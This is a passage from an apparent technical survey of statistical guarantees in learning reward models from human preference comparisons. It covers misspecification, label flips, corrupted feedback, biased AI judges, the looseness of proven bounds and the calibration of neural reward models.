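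The threshold is also a problem because the test depends on which cost is zero, and Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, which don't determine that. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, included terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but HC-RLHF omits them. Absolute judgements, like those in ZO-LBPG, would fix the zero point.

In 30 trials with a small language model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was unsafe as measured by the cost model. With no failures in 30 trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5 percent, just under the guaranteed maximum of 10 percent. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe candidates. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than those of Safe RLHF 46 times and more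 harmful 29 times.

The guarantee covers a single attempt. If a developer keeps training new models until one passes, the chance that an unsafe model passes grows with each attempt. For example, if each model is barely unsafe and has a 10 percent chance of passing on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65 percent. The developer can keep the total chance at or below δ by dividing δ among the attempts, as in a union bound over time.

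Human raters could also replace the cost model in the test. Suppose each of 4,000 held-back answers goes to a randomly chosen person, who says whether it is safe, and 97 percent say yes. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1, the lower limit on the true share of yes replies is 95.3 percent. This limit applies directly to human judgements and does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model or a normal distribution. A developer could use the same test to certify the starting policy for safe exploration.

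## What happens when people do not answer as the model assumes?

The test with human raters did not require a model of how people answer, but the confidence sequences rely on realizability, which means that the true answer probabilities must be in the model class.

A simple failure shows what this assumption does. Suppose A's true lead over B is 2, so a careful person prefers A 88.1 percent of the time. But the person answering presses the wrong button in 10 percent of comparisons. A then wins with probability

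0.9 · 0.881 + 0.1 · 0.119 ≈ 0.805.

### Where the proof uses realizability

Let p be the probability that the true reward function gives to A, q the forecaster's probability, and p̃ the probability with which A actually wins. The expected factor by which a reply multiplies the martingale M is

p̃ · (q/p) + (1 − p̃) · (1 − q)/(1 − p).

If p̃ = p, the probabilities cancel and the expected factor is 1. Kirschner and colleagues note that this cancellation requires realizability. If p = 0.881, p̃ = 0.805 and the forecaster has learned to predict 0.805, the expected factor is 1.055. M then tends to grow, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. M will almost certainly pass 20, at which point the learner discards the true lead.

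The estimate itself settles on a wrong value. A candidate's expected log-loss on a question is the entropy of the reply, which is the same for all candidates, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual answer probability to the candidate's. As replies accumulate, the noise averages out, and the maximum-likelihood estimate tends to the candidate whose answer probabilities on the questions asked are closest to the actual ones in this divergence. For a single pair in which one item is chosen with probability 0.805, the estimated lead tends to log(0.805/0.195) ≈ 1.42.

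The table shows the likelihood-ratio interval with a uniform prior and δ = 0.05, if A wins 80.5 percent of the time throughout. The last column uses a corrected likelihood, explained below.

| Comparisons | Interval for the lead, ignoring flips | Interval with the flip rate built in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 to 2.32 | 0.83 or more |
| 1,000 | 1.14 to 1.71 | 1.53 to 2.65 |
| 10,000 | 1.32 to 1.51 | 1.82 to 2.19 |

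The uncorrected interval excludes the true lead of 2 after about 240 comparisons, and more data only narrow it around 1.42. Large leads shrink the most. With 10 percent flips, no option can win more than 90 percent of the time, so the fitted lead can't exceed log 9 ≈ 2.20. True leads of 5 and 10 shrink to 2.14 and 2.20. The flips don't change the order of the two options, because a flip rate below one half can't turn a majority into a minority.

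### Why the choice of questions changes the target

If the true model is in the class, it is the closest candidate on every question, so the choice of questions affects only how fast the learner finds it. Otherwise, the closest candidate can differ from question to question.

Suppose one unit of accuracy is worth 2 in reward, the learner fits a single weight for accuracy, and people again flip 10 percent of their replies. If all pairs differ by one unit of accuracy, the fitted weight tends to 1.42. If they all differ by two units, the true reward difference is 4 but the fitted difference tends to 2.05, so the weight tends to 1.02. With an equal mix of the two kinds of pairs, it tends to 1.15. An active learner changes this mix as it learns, so the value its estimate approaches also changes.

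Training a chatbot on the fitted rewards further shifts its answers towards those whose rewards the model overestimates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this shift with importance weights, which count a comparison more if the current policy is more likely to produce its answers. The target becomes the reward model in the class that fits best on the current policy's answers, but the class still doesn't contain the true model.

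Sometimes the learner can detect the problem because the confidence set becomes empty. In the equal mix, a forecaster that keeps a separate tally for each kind of pair eventually predicts both win rates correctly, which no single weight can do. After about 2,300 comparisons, every candidate's log-loss exceeds the forecaster's by more than log 20, so the set is empty. If the class were correct, this would happen with probability at most 5 percent, so the learner has good evidence against the class. A set defined by distance from the best fit can't provide this evidence, because it always contains the best fit.

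### Building a known flip rate into the likelihood

If the learner knows the flip rate, it can replace σ(lead) with 0.1 + 0.8·σ(lead) as the probability that A wins. The model class then contains the true model again, the forecaster stays the same, and the interval in the last column of the table narrows toward 2.

A flip rate can be known exactly if people add the flips on purpose. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2024) studies labels that a randomiser flips to protect privacy. The randomiser reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), where a smaller ε means more privacy, so a flip rate of 0.1 corresponds to ε = log 9 ≈ 2.20. The paper's error bound for the corrected likelihood holds only if ε exceeds the largest possible reward difference, because otherwise the log-loss may not be convex.

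They therefore propose a second loss. With 10 percent flips and up to a constant factor, it is

0.9 · (log-loss of the reported reply) − 0.1 · (log-loss of the opposite reply).

Averaged over the flips, the new loss is proportional to the log-loss of the true reply, and it is convex for any ε > 0. The flips increase the error bound by a factor of (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is 1.25 here, and a nearly matching lower bound has been proved. However, the new loss doesn't correspond to a probability for each reply, so the likelihood-ratio martingale still requires the corrected likelihood.

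The factor of 1.25 understates the effect of flipped answers when the lead is large. By the large-sample formula, flipping 10 percent of answers multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1.6 for a tie, 2.3 for a lead of 2 and 22 for a lead of 5. With a lead of 5, about 150 comparisons produce one genuine upset, and the flips add about 15 false ones.

If the flip rate is unknown, a learner can't determine it from a single pair, because a win rate of 80.5 percent fits both a lead of 1.42 without flips and a lead of 2 with 10 percent flips. A learner that knows only that the flip rate is at most 10 percent can never rule out any lead between 1.42 and 2. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary between questions and learns it from their features. Its guarantee that the estimated flip rates converge assumes that the learner already has an accurate reward model, which is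 what the learner originally needed to obtain.

### A limited number of corrupted answers

An attacker can choose which replies to flip, but if at most C replies are known to be flipped, the confidence set can be enlarged to allow for them. One flip changes the difference between two candidates' log-losses by the difference between their predicted leads. If leads are between −2 and 2, this change is at most 4, so adding 4C to the radius restores the guarantee. In the running example with ten features, ten flipped replies would raise the net's radius from 72.9 to 112.9, whichever replies the attacker chose.

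Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, reduce this cost with weights. Their attacker sees the question and the true reply before deciding whether to flip it. A flip does the most damage in a direction the learner has hardly tested, so a comparison with feature difference z gets the weight

w = min(1, α/√(z⊤Σ⁻¹z)).

The matrix Σ is the sum of w·zz⊤/κ over earlier questions, plus a multiple of the identity. One flip can then move the estimate by at most α, measured in the norm given by Σ, and all the flips together can move it by at most αC. Choosing α proportional to 1/C keeps this total bound constant. However, the learner also gives less weight to honest replies to unfamiliar questions.

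With high probability, the regret is at most of order κd(√T + C), ignoring logarithms, and Di and colleagues prove that this is the best possible order for general link functions. For σ, they remove κ from the √T term but not from the C term, and the bound gains a polynomial factor in the size of the rewards. An attacker can wait for a question where one option is almost certain to win, because an unexpected answer there changes the fit most.

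The regret bound keeps the same growth rate with up to about √T corrupted replies in T rounds, or 100 in 10,000. People who press the wrong button 10 percent of the time would corrupt 1,000. The number of corrupted replies, C, would then grow in proportion to T, and so would the bound. The learner also has to supply a value for C. If the true number is higher, the only remaining guarantee is that regret grows no faster than T.

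Corrupted feedback increases regret more when the aim is to avoid rare bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, measure a policy by its average reward over the worst fraction α of its runs. Focusing on the worst tenth of runs multiplies the regret term from ordinary noise by about 3 and the term from corruption by 10. In simulations with four kinds of attack, their weighted method had lower regret than an unweighted version, and its confidence sets kept their coverage.

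### Different tastes, cycles and drift

The model can also fail when annotators make no mistakes but have different preferences, because a single score can't represent groups that disagree. Suppose half the annotators give A a lead of 5 and the other half give it a lead of −1. A wins 63 percent of comparisons, so the pooled estimate of its lead tends to 0.54, not the average lead of 2.

With three answers, pooled preferences can form a cycle. If equal shares of people rank them A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair will score all three answers the same. If the data include no comparisons of A with C, the model will score A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It will then predict that A beats C 80 percent of the time, when C actually wins 67 percent of the time.

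Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, replace the reward function with a function that directly gives a win probability for each pair of answers. Their confidence set contains the candidate functions whose predictions on past comparisons are close to those of the best-fitting one. They seek a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, apart from a penalty for departing from the reference policy. In the cycle of three answers, this policy gives each answer one third of the time. They also trained a reward model and a direct preference model on the same data, both starting from LLaMA3-8B. The preference model was right on 94.8 percent of reasoning comparisons and the reward model on 87.8 percent, but the two were nearly equal on ordinary chat. The method no longer gives each answer its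 own score, and it still assumes that the true preference function is among the candidates.

Drift breaks the assumption that a reply depends on the past only through the question. If A's true reward is 2 higher than B's for 500 comparisons and equal to it for the next 500, the pooled estimate of the difference is about 0.80, which is wrong for both periods. The confidence interval after 500 comparisons has a lower end of 1.54, and the one after 1,000 has an upper end of 1.05, so the two don't overlap. This is evidence that something has changed, because a valid confidence sequence would, with high probability, contain one fixed value throughout.

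Kirschner and colleagues note that the candidates' probabilities may depend on the whole history. The learner could, for example, add a weight for how good the previous answer was. The martingale proof still works, because the history is fixed before the next reply. With the Gaussian prior from the running example, one such weight adds at most 3.5 to the radius after 1,000 comparisons. This approach covers only the kinds of dependence that the learner includes.

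### Answers meant to influence the result

Some people have a stake in the learner's estimates. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* considers an electricity grid operator that pays households to shift their consumption. The operator asks each household K comparison questions, estimates its costs and chooses the plan with the lowest total estimated cost. A household might exaggerate its costs in the hope of a higher payment.

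The operator therefore uses Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which base each household's payment on the other households' costs. Under these payments, a household does best when the plan minimises its own true costs plus the others' estimated costs. Truthful answers produce nearly that plan, because they let the operator estimate the household's cost differences to within an error ε_K. With probability at least 1 − δ, lying therefore gains the household at most ε_K, which is of order d·√(log(1/δ)/K), up to logarithms. Halving this bound takes about four times as many questions.

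So an error bound for honest answers also limits the incentive to lie, provided that the household's interests can be expressed in money and truthful answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound doesn't show that anyone is honest. An annotator who wants a chatbot to promote a particular product has an interest that these payments don't cover.

### AI judges in place of people

Developers often replace some human comparisons with cheaper ones from a language model, which may have systematic biases of its own. Suppose people pick the more accurate answer 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1 under the logistic model. An AI judge picks it 83 percent of the time when it is the longer answer and 63 percent when it is the shorter. If the two cases are equally common in a test set, the length bias averages out and the judge matches the human rate of 73 percent.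 But if active selection chooses pairs in which the accurate answer is longer 80 percent of the time, the judge picks it 79 percent of the time, and the fitted reward difference rises to 1.3.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, derive the general form of this effect. If δ(z) is the judge's error in probability on pair z, x(z) the feature difference and ω(z) how much more often the learner selects the pair than the test set does, then selection adds

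average over the test set of (ω(z) − 1)·δ(z)·x(z)

to the force that pulls the fit away from the human rewards. Calibrating the judge on the test set doesn't remove this term.

An alternative is to fit the models of human and judge replies together. Human replies follow σ(⟨θ, x⟩) and the judge's follow σ(⟨θ, x⟩ + ⟨a, w⟩), where the features w describe the judge's possible biases. A comparison is useful only if it can separate the human weights θ from the bias weights a. With one weight of each kind and no human replies, the information about θ is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ measures how closely x and w vary together across the selected pairs. At ρ = 0.8, only 36 percent remains. Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD) subtracts this loss from the information and chooses the pairs that minimise the expected harm to the final policy.

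In a test using 17 AI judges and 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, NAOD's policy regret was 29.1 percent lower than that of the same rule without the adjustment, and 18.9 percent lower than that of D-optimal design. But this regret was measured against a reward model fitted to other human data. Accuracy in predicting new human choices was nearly the same for NAOD (58.27 percent) and random selection (58.22 percent).

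The method also needs bias features, which Du and colleagues learned from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI replies. They didn't count these comparisons in the labelling budgets. In a simulation with 960 new labels of each kind, the unadjusted rule did better when there were fewer than about 960 earlier comparisons, and NAOD did better when there were twice as many. The theory describes average loss as the number of labels grows, so it gives no confidence set with a failure probability δ.

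### What survives without a correct model

Kirschner and colleagues prove that sequential likelihood mixing can still work if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members' probabilities. Let q* be the member closest to the truth and ν any other member. Moving slightly from q* towards ν stays inside the class, so it can't reduce the divergence from the truth. The divergence therefore changes at a rate that can't be negative. This rate is 1 − E[ν/q*], where E is the average over actual replies, so the expected likelihood ratio of ν to q* is at most 1. That makes the ratio a supermartingale, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence set contains q*.

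The theorem therefore guarantees coverage only of the closest approximation to the truth, which in the flip example is a lead of 1.42. Its convexity condition also excludes most reward models. In the accuracy example, averaging the predictions for weights 0 and 2 gives win probabilities of 0.69 and 0.74 for pairs that differ by one and two units. A single weight that gives 0.69 for the first pair gives 0.83 for the second, so no single weight reproduces the average. Adding all mixtures to the class would describe a population whose members have different reward functions, but the candidates would no longer all be single reward functions. If the learner may choose any question, the same q* must also be the closest member of the class on every question.

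Another result holds for any noise with sufficiently light tails, provided the class contains the correct average reply. This helps with numerical ratings but not with yes/no replies, because the average of a yes/no reply determines its whole distribution.

A learner that accepts some safety violations can do without a correct model. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents Safe-BOCP, an algorithm that adjusts the width of its safety interval according to past mistakes, an idea from online conformal prediction. The algorithm keeps a score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls after each safe one. A higher score means a wider interval and more caution. When the score reaches 1, the interval becomes infinitely wide, and the algorithm uses only options known to be safe at the start.

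If each trial reveals without noise whether the option was safe, simple counting shows that the share of unsafe trials by the end of the run is at most a chosen limit. This holds for any safety function, and a bad model only makes the search less efficient. With a limit of 30 percent and 50 trials, up to 15 trials may be unsafe, and the guarantee doesn't restrict how unsafe each one is.

In a simulation with the wrong kernel, Safe-BOCP stayed below this limit. SafeOpt, an earlier method designed to avoid all violations by using lower confidence bounds, exceeded 30 percent for much of the run. When the kernel and the norm bound were correct, SafeOpt had no violations, which Safe-BOCP does not guarantee.

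With noisy feedback, Safe-BOCP counts a trial as unsafe unless the measured safety exceeds the threshold by a buffer. The limit on the share of violations then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but setting the buffer requires knowing how likely large measurement errors are. Suppose an option is safe when at least half of all people would approve it. A single yes/no reply is too noisy, because an option just below the threshold still gets a yes almost half the time. If the learner asked 100 people about each option, Hoeffding's inequality would give a buffer of 17 percentage points for 25 trials and δ = 0.1, so any option with less than about 67 percent approval in its sample would count as unsafe. This requires independent replies but no Bradley–Terry model.

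## How tight are the bounds in practice, and what is used for neural reward models?

Even when people answer exactly as the model assumes, a proven bound can be too wide to use. In the running example with ten features and 1,000 comparisons, the textbook interval limits the error on a reward difference to 0.41. The ellipsoid of Lee and colleagues limits it to 4.60, and it would take about 137,000 comparisons to reach 0.5.

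### Where the extra width comes from

The ratio of 4.60 to 0.41 is about 11, which splits into four factors. The second row uses the Gaussian-prior radius of 20.0 and treats the log-loss as exactly quadratic.

| Source of extra width | Factor | Error limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Covering all directions at once | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Covering all times and any rule for choosing questions | 1.5 | 1.33 |
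| Replacing the log-loss set by an ellipsoid | 1.4 | 1.84 |
| A looser radius and a worst-case curvature factor | 2.5 | 4.60 |

A better proof cannot remove the first factor, because in large samples it is exact for any set of intervals whose widths are proportional to the standard errors. It grows roughly like the square root of the number of features, and with 4,096 features it is 33. A developer who needs only a fixed list of pairs can use much narrower intervals. A union bound covers a million pairs chosen in advance by widening each textbook interval by a factor of 2.8, regardless of the number of features.

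The second factor is partly unavoidable. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a radius that holds at all times must grow at least like log log t, but log log t stays below 3 until t reaches about 500 million. Allowing any choice of questions increases the radius more. Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy proved that if rewards are unbounded, some sets of questions require a radius of order d·log(en/d). Their result doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't show how far below 20.0 the radius in this example could go.

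The third factor disappears if the learner works with the log-loss set directly, which takes more computation. It also shrinks with more data and is only 1.1 once the error limit has fallen to 0.5.

The fourth comes entirely from the proofs. A worst-case cover counts candidates in every direction, while the Gaussian formula counts only those in directions that the questions tested. The constants are much worse for general classes, and no known lower bound requires the factor of 60 in the radius of Ben Yahmed and colleagues.

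Lower bounds also show when dependence on κ is unavoidable. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a result by Bakhtiari and colleagues that, in generalized linear models, an eluder dimension defined over the whole class must grow with κ. The local version used by Ben Yahmed and colleagues avoids this growth, so the factor came from the older measure of complexity. The factor is unavoidable, however, when estimating the size of one large lead with no intermediate options to compare. Any method then needs the 88,000 comparisons calculated earlier for a lead of 10.

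### Radii chosen by hand

Many researchers prove one radius and run their experiments with another, but Lee et al. and Emmenegger et al. each ran their algorithms with the radius they had proved.

| Experiment | Value used | Value from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 30 comparisons | √t, about 5.5 | at least 597 |
| Chen and colleagues, safe exploration with 64 voters | about 2.5 standard errors | about 1,270, for margins of at most 0.52 |
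| Jia | a penalty instead of a radius | a log-loss radius |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues, linear rewards | not stated | about 34,000 |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues, neural competitors | a fixed multiplier of 1.0 | a multiplier that depends on the number of rounds |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | 1 or 2 standard deviations | no proof |

A smaller radius can void the guarantee even if the set still usually contains the truth. In the running example, the Gaussian-prior radius of 20.0 consists of 17.0 for the ten unknown weights and 3.0 for δ = 0.05. If a developer uses a radius of 10 instead, solving the formula for δ gives about 1,100, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Yet by the large-sample approximation, a set with radius 10 contains the truth about 97 percent of the time at one moment fixed in advance, if the questions don't depend on the replies.

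Tuning the radius makes the bounds harder to judge. A developer who picks the radius with the best benchmark score is selecting for useful exploration, and a confidence set may explore well even if it often excludes the true reward function. The radius doesn't affect some selection rules. For example, Das and colleagues' algorithm selects the pair with the largest width for comparison, and multiplying every width by the same positive number doesn't change which pair that is. The radius matters when the learner adds the width to a fitted reward, or uses it to decide when to stop or whether an action is safe.

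### Large-sample intervals

The classical alternative gives up the guarantee at every sample size and relies on an approximation that improves with more data. Because the linear reward model is a logistic regression, as Liu and colleagues point out, the standard theory for such models applies. It gives intervals for contrasts, which are combinations of rewards whose coefficients add up to zero, such as the difference between two answers. For a pair with feature difference z, the approximate 95 percent interval is

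⟨θ̂, z⟩ ± 1.96·√(z⊤H⁻¹z).

In the earlier example with accuracy and length, this puts the length weight within 0.29 of its estimate after 1,000 comparisons, compared with 1.11 for the ellipsoid. It still gives no interval for a direction that none of the questions tested.

The interval requires a correct model. As noted earlier, the pair and the number of comparisons must also be fixed in advance, and the questions must not depend on the replies. The number of comparisons must be large relative to the number of features. With fewer comparisons than the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, some weight vector will usually predict every reply correctly, so there is no finite estimate on which to center an interval.

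Adaptive questions cause errors in confidence limits even with plenty of data. Suppose B and C are both exactly as good as A. A person compares each of them with A 100 times, and the learner then drops whichever looks worse. A one-sided 95 percent upper limit on an option's reward should be too low 5 percent of the time, but for the dropped option it is too low 9.75 percent of the time, because that option was dropped for its lower estimate. The two-sided 95 percent interval still contains the true reward 95 percent of the time here, because it is too low more often but too high less often. But learners mostly use one-sided limits, for example to check whether an option might still be the best or is certainly safe.

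The approximation also requires H to be nearly the same from run to run. A learner that asks mostly about whichever option did well early by chance can violate this, however long it runs. Repeated looks also make a miss more likely. In the earlier calculation, ten looks raised the chance from 5 to 19 percent.

### Intervals from past choices

*A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio without assuming a particular curve such as σ. In its setting, N people each choose repeatedly between the same two options, such as two shops. Each choice has an intensity, such as the amount spent. A person chooses the first shop next with probability h(R), where R is the share of their past spending that went to that shop. The only assumption about the shape of h is that it never decreases.

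To get an interval for h at a given share, they fit h twice by maximum likelihood, once freely and once with its value at that share fixed at a candidate h₀. They keep h₀ in the interval if fixing it raises the log-loss by no more than a cutoff. This resembles the log-loss sets of the earlier sections, but the cutoff comes from a large-sample distribution instead of Ville's inequality. That distribution contains no unknown quantities, whereas an interval built from the estimate's standard error would require estimating the slope of h, which is difficult. Taking log-odds turns the interval for h into one for the first option's lead in reward.

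This flexibility makes the error shrink more slowly, like N^(−1/3) instead of N^(−1/2), so halving the error takes eight times as many people instead of four.

The method allows a person's choices to depend on their own past, which the standing assumptions of the sequential bounds exclude, because it treats people as independent and identically distributed and each makes a limited number of choices. But the interval holds only at one share chosen in advance and one fixed N. If a recommender used early customers' choices to decide what to show later ones, the customers would no longer be independent. The theory also requires the past share to vary continuously, which fails for plain one-bit choices without intensities because a limited number of them allows only finitely many shares.

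### What theory exists for neural networks

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why a reward model has to share information between answers, through features or a network, instead of estimating a separate score for each. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N·log N comparisons. A public ranking of 130 chatbots easily meets this requirement, with 1.7 million comparisons and more than 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons, which is too few.

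One line of theory studies very wide networks. The wider the network, the less training changes each weight, and in the limit the network behaves like a linear model. Its features are the gradients of its output with respect to the weights at the start of training. The methods for linear and kernel rewards then apply, using the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs' gradients. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 result of this kind by Verma and colleagues, with regret of order κ·d̃·√T, where the effective dimension d̃ measures how many directions the gradients cover.

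Deployed reward models don't fit this description, because developers train the whole language model so that its features will change, while the linear approximation assumes that they barely do. The experiments are also far from the wide limit. Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran Verma and colleagues' method with two hidden layers of 50 units. Their test had only 30 options, whose feature differences span at most 29 directions, so it provides little evidence about a chatbot that keeps receiving new prompts.

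The other line of theory bounds the average error of a network trained with the Bradley–Terry log-loss. Sun and colleagues assume a known, fixed embedding that turns each prompt and answer into d numbers between 0 and 1, and a smooth true reward function of these numbers. They bound the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted answer probabilities, after capping large log-ratios. Apart from logarithms and constants, the bound for n comparisons shrinks like

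n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)).

Here β measures the smoothness of the true function, and α is larger when near-certain comparisons are rarer. The bound on the error of a reward difference shrinks like the square root of this expression. The bound also contains the reciprocal of the slope of σ, so it is looser for large reward differences, and it holds only on a large part of the embedding space.

With α = 1, β = 2 and ten embedding dimensions, halving the bound on the reward error takes 128 times as many comparisons, the same as in the bound by Luo and colleagues. With 4,096 dimensions, it takes about 10^617 times as many. That factor is for the hardest smooth function of 4,096 variables. Real rewards are probably much simpler, but the theorem's bound doesn't improve for simpler functions.

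The result also assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. It averages over answers from the language model that produced the training data, and optimising the chatbot changes those answers. The bound is on the expected error, so it has no failure probability δ and gives no interval for a particular pair.

Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the order of responses alone, which is often all a developer needs. The final lower bound on the share of correctly ordered pairs is above zero only if the reward model disagrees with the annotators in fewer than 6.25 percent of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect ranking disagrees with the annotators 27 percent of the time when the two responses' rewards differ by 1, and the disagreement falls below 6.25 percent only when they differ by more than 2.7.

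### Ensembles in ActiveUltraFeedback

Developers often train several networks and set the width of the bounds from how much their estimates disagree. *ActiveUltraFeedback* is a recent large example. For each prompt, 30 language models each write an answer. A frozen reward model with four billion parameters turns each answer into features, and 20 small networks estimate its reward from them. The upper and lower bounds are the average of the 20 estimates plus or minus β standard deviations. The program uses these bounds to choose two answers per prompt, gets a label for the pair, and retrains the small networks after every 64 prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tried β = 1 and β = 2 and kept the value that gave the better benchmark score.

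They compared several selection rules on about 61,000 prompts. For each rule, they trained a reward model and, separately, a chatbot on the resulting data. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and on the average of four chatbot benchmarks. They treat differences of at least 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and 0.008 on the chatbot average as significant.

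| Selection rule | Reward model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax: widest interval for the win probability | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two answers that might be best | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB: rule from *Bandits with Preference Feedback* | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| DRTS: one answer that might be best, one that might be worst | 0.312 | 0.127 |
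| DeltaUCB: largest optimistic win probability | 0.339 | 0.120 |

The two rules designed for low regret did worse than random selection on both tests. They usually selected two excellent answers to compare. The preferred and rejected answers averaged 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5 with double Thompson sampling, compared with 4.75 and 1.97 with DRTS. Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat those trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection or the two low-regret rules.

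The advantage for reward models is less certain. Over five random seeds, DeltaUCB averaged 0.282 with a standard deviation of 0.011, far below the 0.339 in the main comparison and about the same as random selection. Different settings may explain the gap, since the researchers tuned β and other settings separately for reward models and chatbots.

These results show that the limits help to choose training data, which doesn't require them to contain the true reward. Three features of the design make it hard to say what they should contain:

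- The labels come from a language model, Qwen3 235B, which scores every answer once without randomness. Asking again about the same pair would give the same reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with a certain winner has an infinite reward difference, so the size of the fitted rewards depends on the penalties used in training.
- The interval for a difference adds the standard deviations of the two answers. If their errors were independent, normal and equally large, β = 1 would give 84 percent coverage and β = 2 would give 99.5 percent. But networks that disagree about both rewards by the same amount agree about the difference, and this interval would still be wide. The standard deviation of the 20 estimated differences would avoid the problem.
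- A penalty keeps each network near its random starting point so that the networks don't all become the same. The researchers tuned how fast this penalty fades, so the width depends partly on the schedule.

### Calibration of several uncertainty methods

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares five ways to represent uncertainty in a small neural reward model. The paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a Gaussian distribution over the network's parameters and updates it after each reply with an extended Kalman filter, which linearizes σ of the reward difference around the current estimate. To reduce computation, the method varies the parameters only within a 200-dimensional subspace found from the path of a short initial training run.

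The four competing methods were an ensemble of five networks, dropout (switching off random parts of one network), a Laplace approximation, and random sampling of the last layer's weights. Each method learned 12 simulated control tasks from eight initial comparisons and 60 more, with 12 runs per task. A simulator drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and about 5 to 15 percent of them favoured the worse attempt.

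PreferenceEKF predicted new comparisons better than the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation. Its advantage over last-layer sampling was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), but PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes and last-layer sampling took 780. In a separate test with five sampled networks per method, the average log-likelihood was −0.22 for PreferenceEKF, −0.52 for the ensemble and −0.77 for dropout, which did worse than random guessing (−0.69). Choosing questions by expected information clearly helped the ensemble, but for PreferenceEKF the gain over random questions was not significant (p = 0.077).

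They also measured calibration, meaning whether predictions made with, for example, 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Expected calibration error groups the predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the ensemble with active questions. The results appear only as curves, which come from three runs on a single task, according to the caption.

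Calibration error depends only on the predicted probability, so a well-calibrated model can still have intervals that miss the true value. Suppose half of all pairs have a true win probability of 0.6 and half of 0.8, and a model predicts 0.7 for every pair with an interval from 0.69 to 0.71. Its calibration error is zero because the predicted winner wins 70 percent of the time, but its intervals never contain the true probability.

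One reason to check the filter's intervals is that it assumes a noise variance of 0.07 for every reply, while the true variance is p(1 − p). The two agree when one side wins about 92 percent of the time, so the assumption suits labels with few mistakes. For a tie the true variance is 0.25, so the filter treats the reply as at least 3.6 times as informative as it is. If near-ties supplied most of the data in some direction, a nominal 95 percent interval there would cover the truth at most about 70 percent of the time. Zhou and Biyik chose the noise levels by trying several values and found that performance was sensitive to them, so the width of the intervals also depends on tuning.

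With labels from crowdworkers instead of the simulator, none of the five methods predicted comparisons well, and choosing questions actively didn't help any of them. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent.

### An experiment that would measure coverage

Neither project measured how often its intervals contain the true reward difference. Emmenegger and colleagues did this for their likelihood-ratio sets by repeating the whole procedure 200 times with a known true function. The same test could be run on neural reward models.

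*ActiveUltraFeedback* already has most of the necessary data, because its judge scored all 30 answers to every prompt in advance. An experimenter could define the true reward as twice the judge's score, so that the true difference is known for every pair, and draw each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model. One run of the selection loop takes about 32 GPU hours, so 200 runs would take 6,400, or about 3 percent of the 200,000 the project used in total. If the true coverage were 95 percent, the estimate from 200 runs would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

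In each run, the experimenter should record whether the interval contains the true difference

1. for a pair chosen before the run, at the end of the run
2. for the same pair at every one of the roughly 950 updates
3. for the two answers that the fitted model ranks highest on a given prompt
4. for all pairs in a held-out test set at once.

The first measurement corresponds to a textbook interval, and the others add requirements that the proven bounds are designed to meet. Repeating the runs with random questions would show how much the adaptive choice reduces coverage. Another set of runs could use a true reward generated by a network of the same kind as the 20 in the ensemble. If coverage were good in those runs but poor with the judge's scores, the cause would be a true reward that the networks can't represent.

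Nobody knows the true reward for real people, but repeated judgements of the same pair give an estimate of its win probability. If 100 people judged each of 500 held-out pairs, the share preferring the first answer would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points for each pair. This would take 50,000 judgements and would detect intervals that miss the true win probability by 15 percentage points or more.
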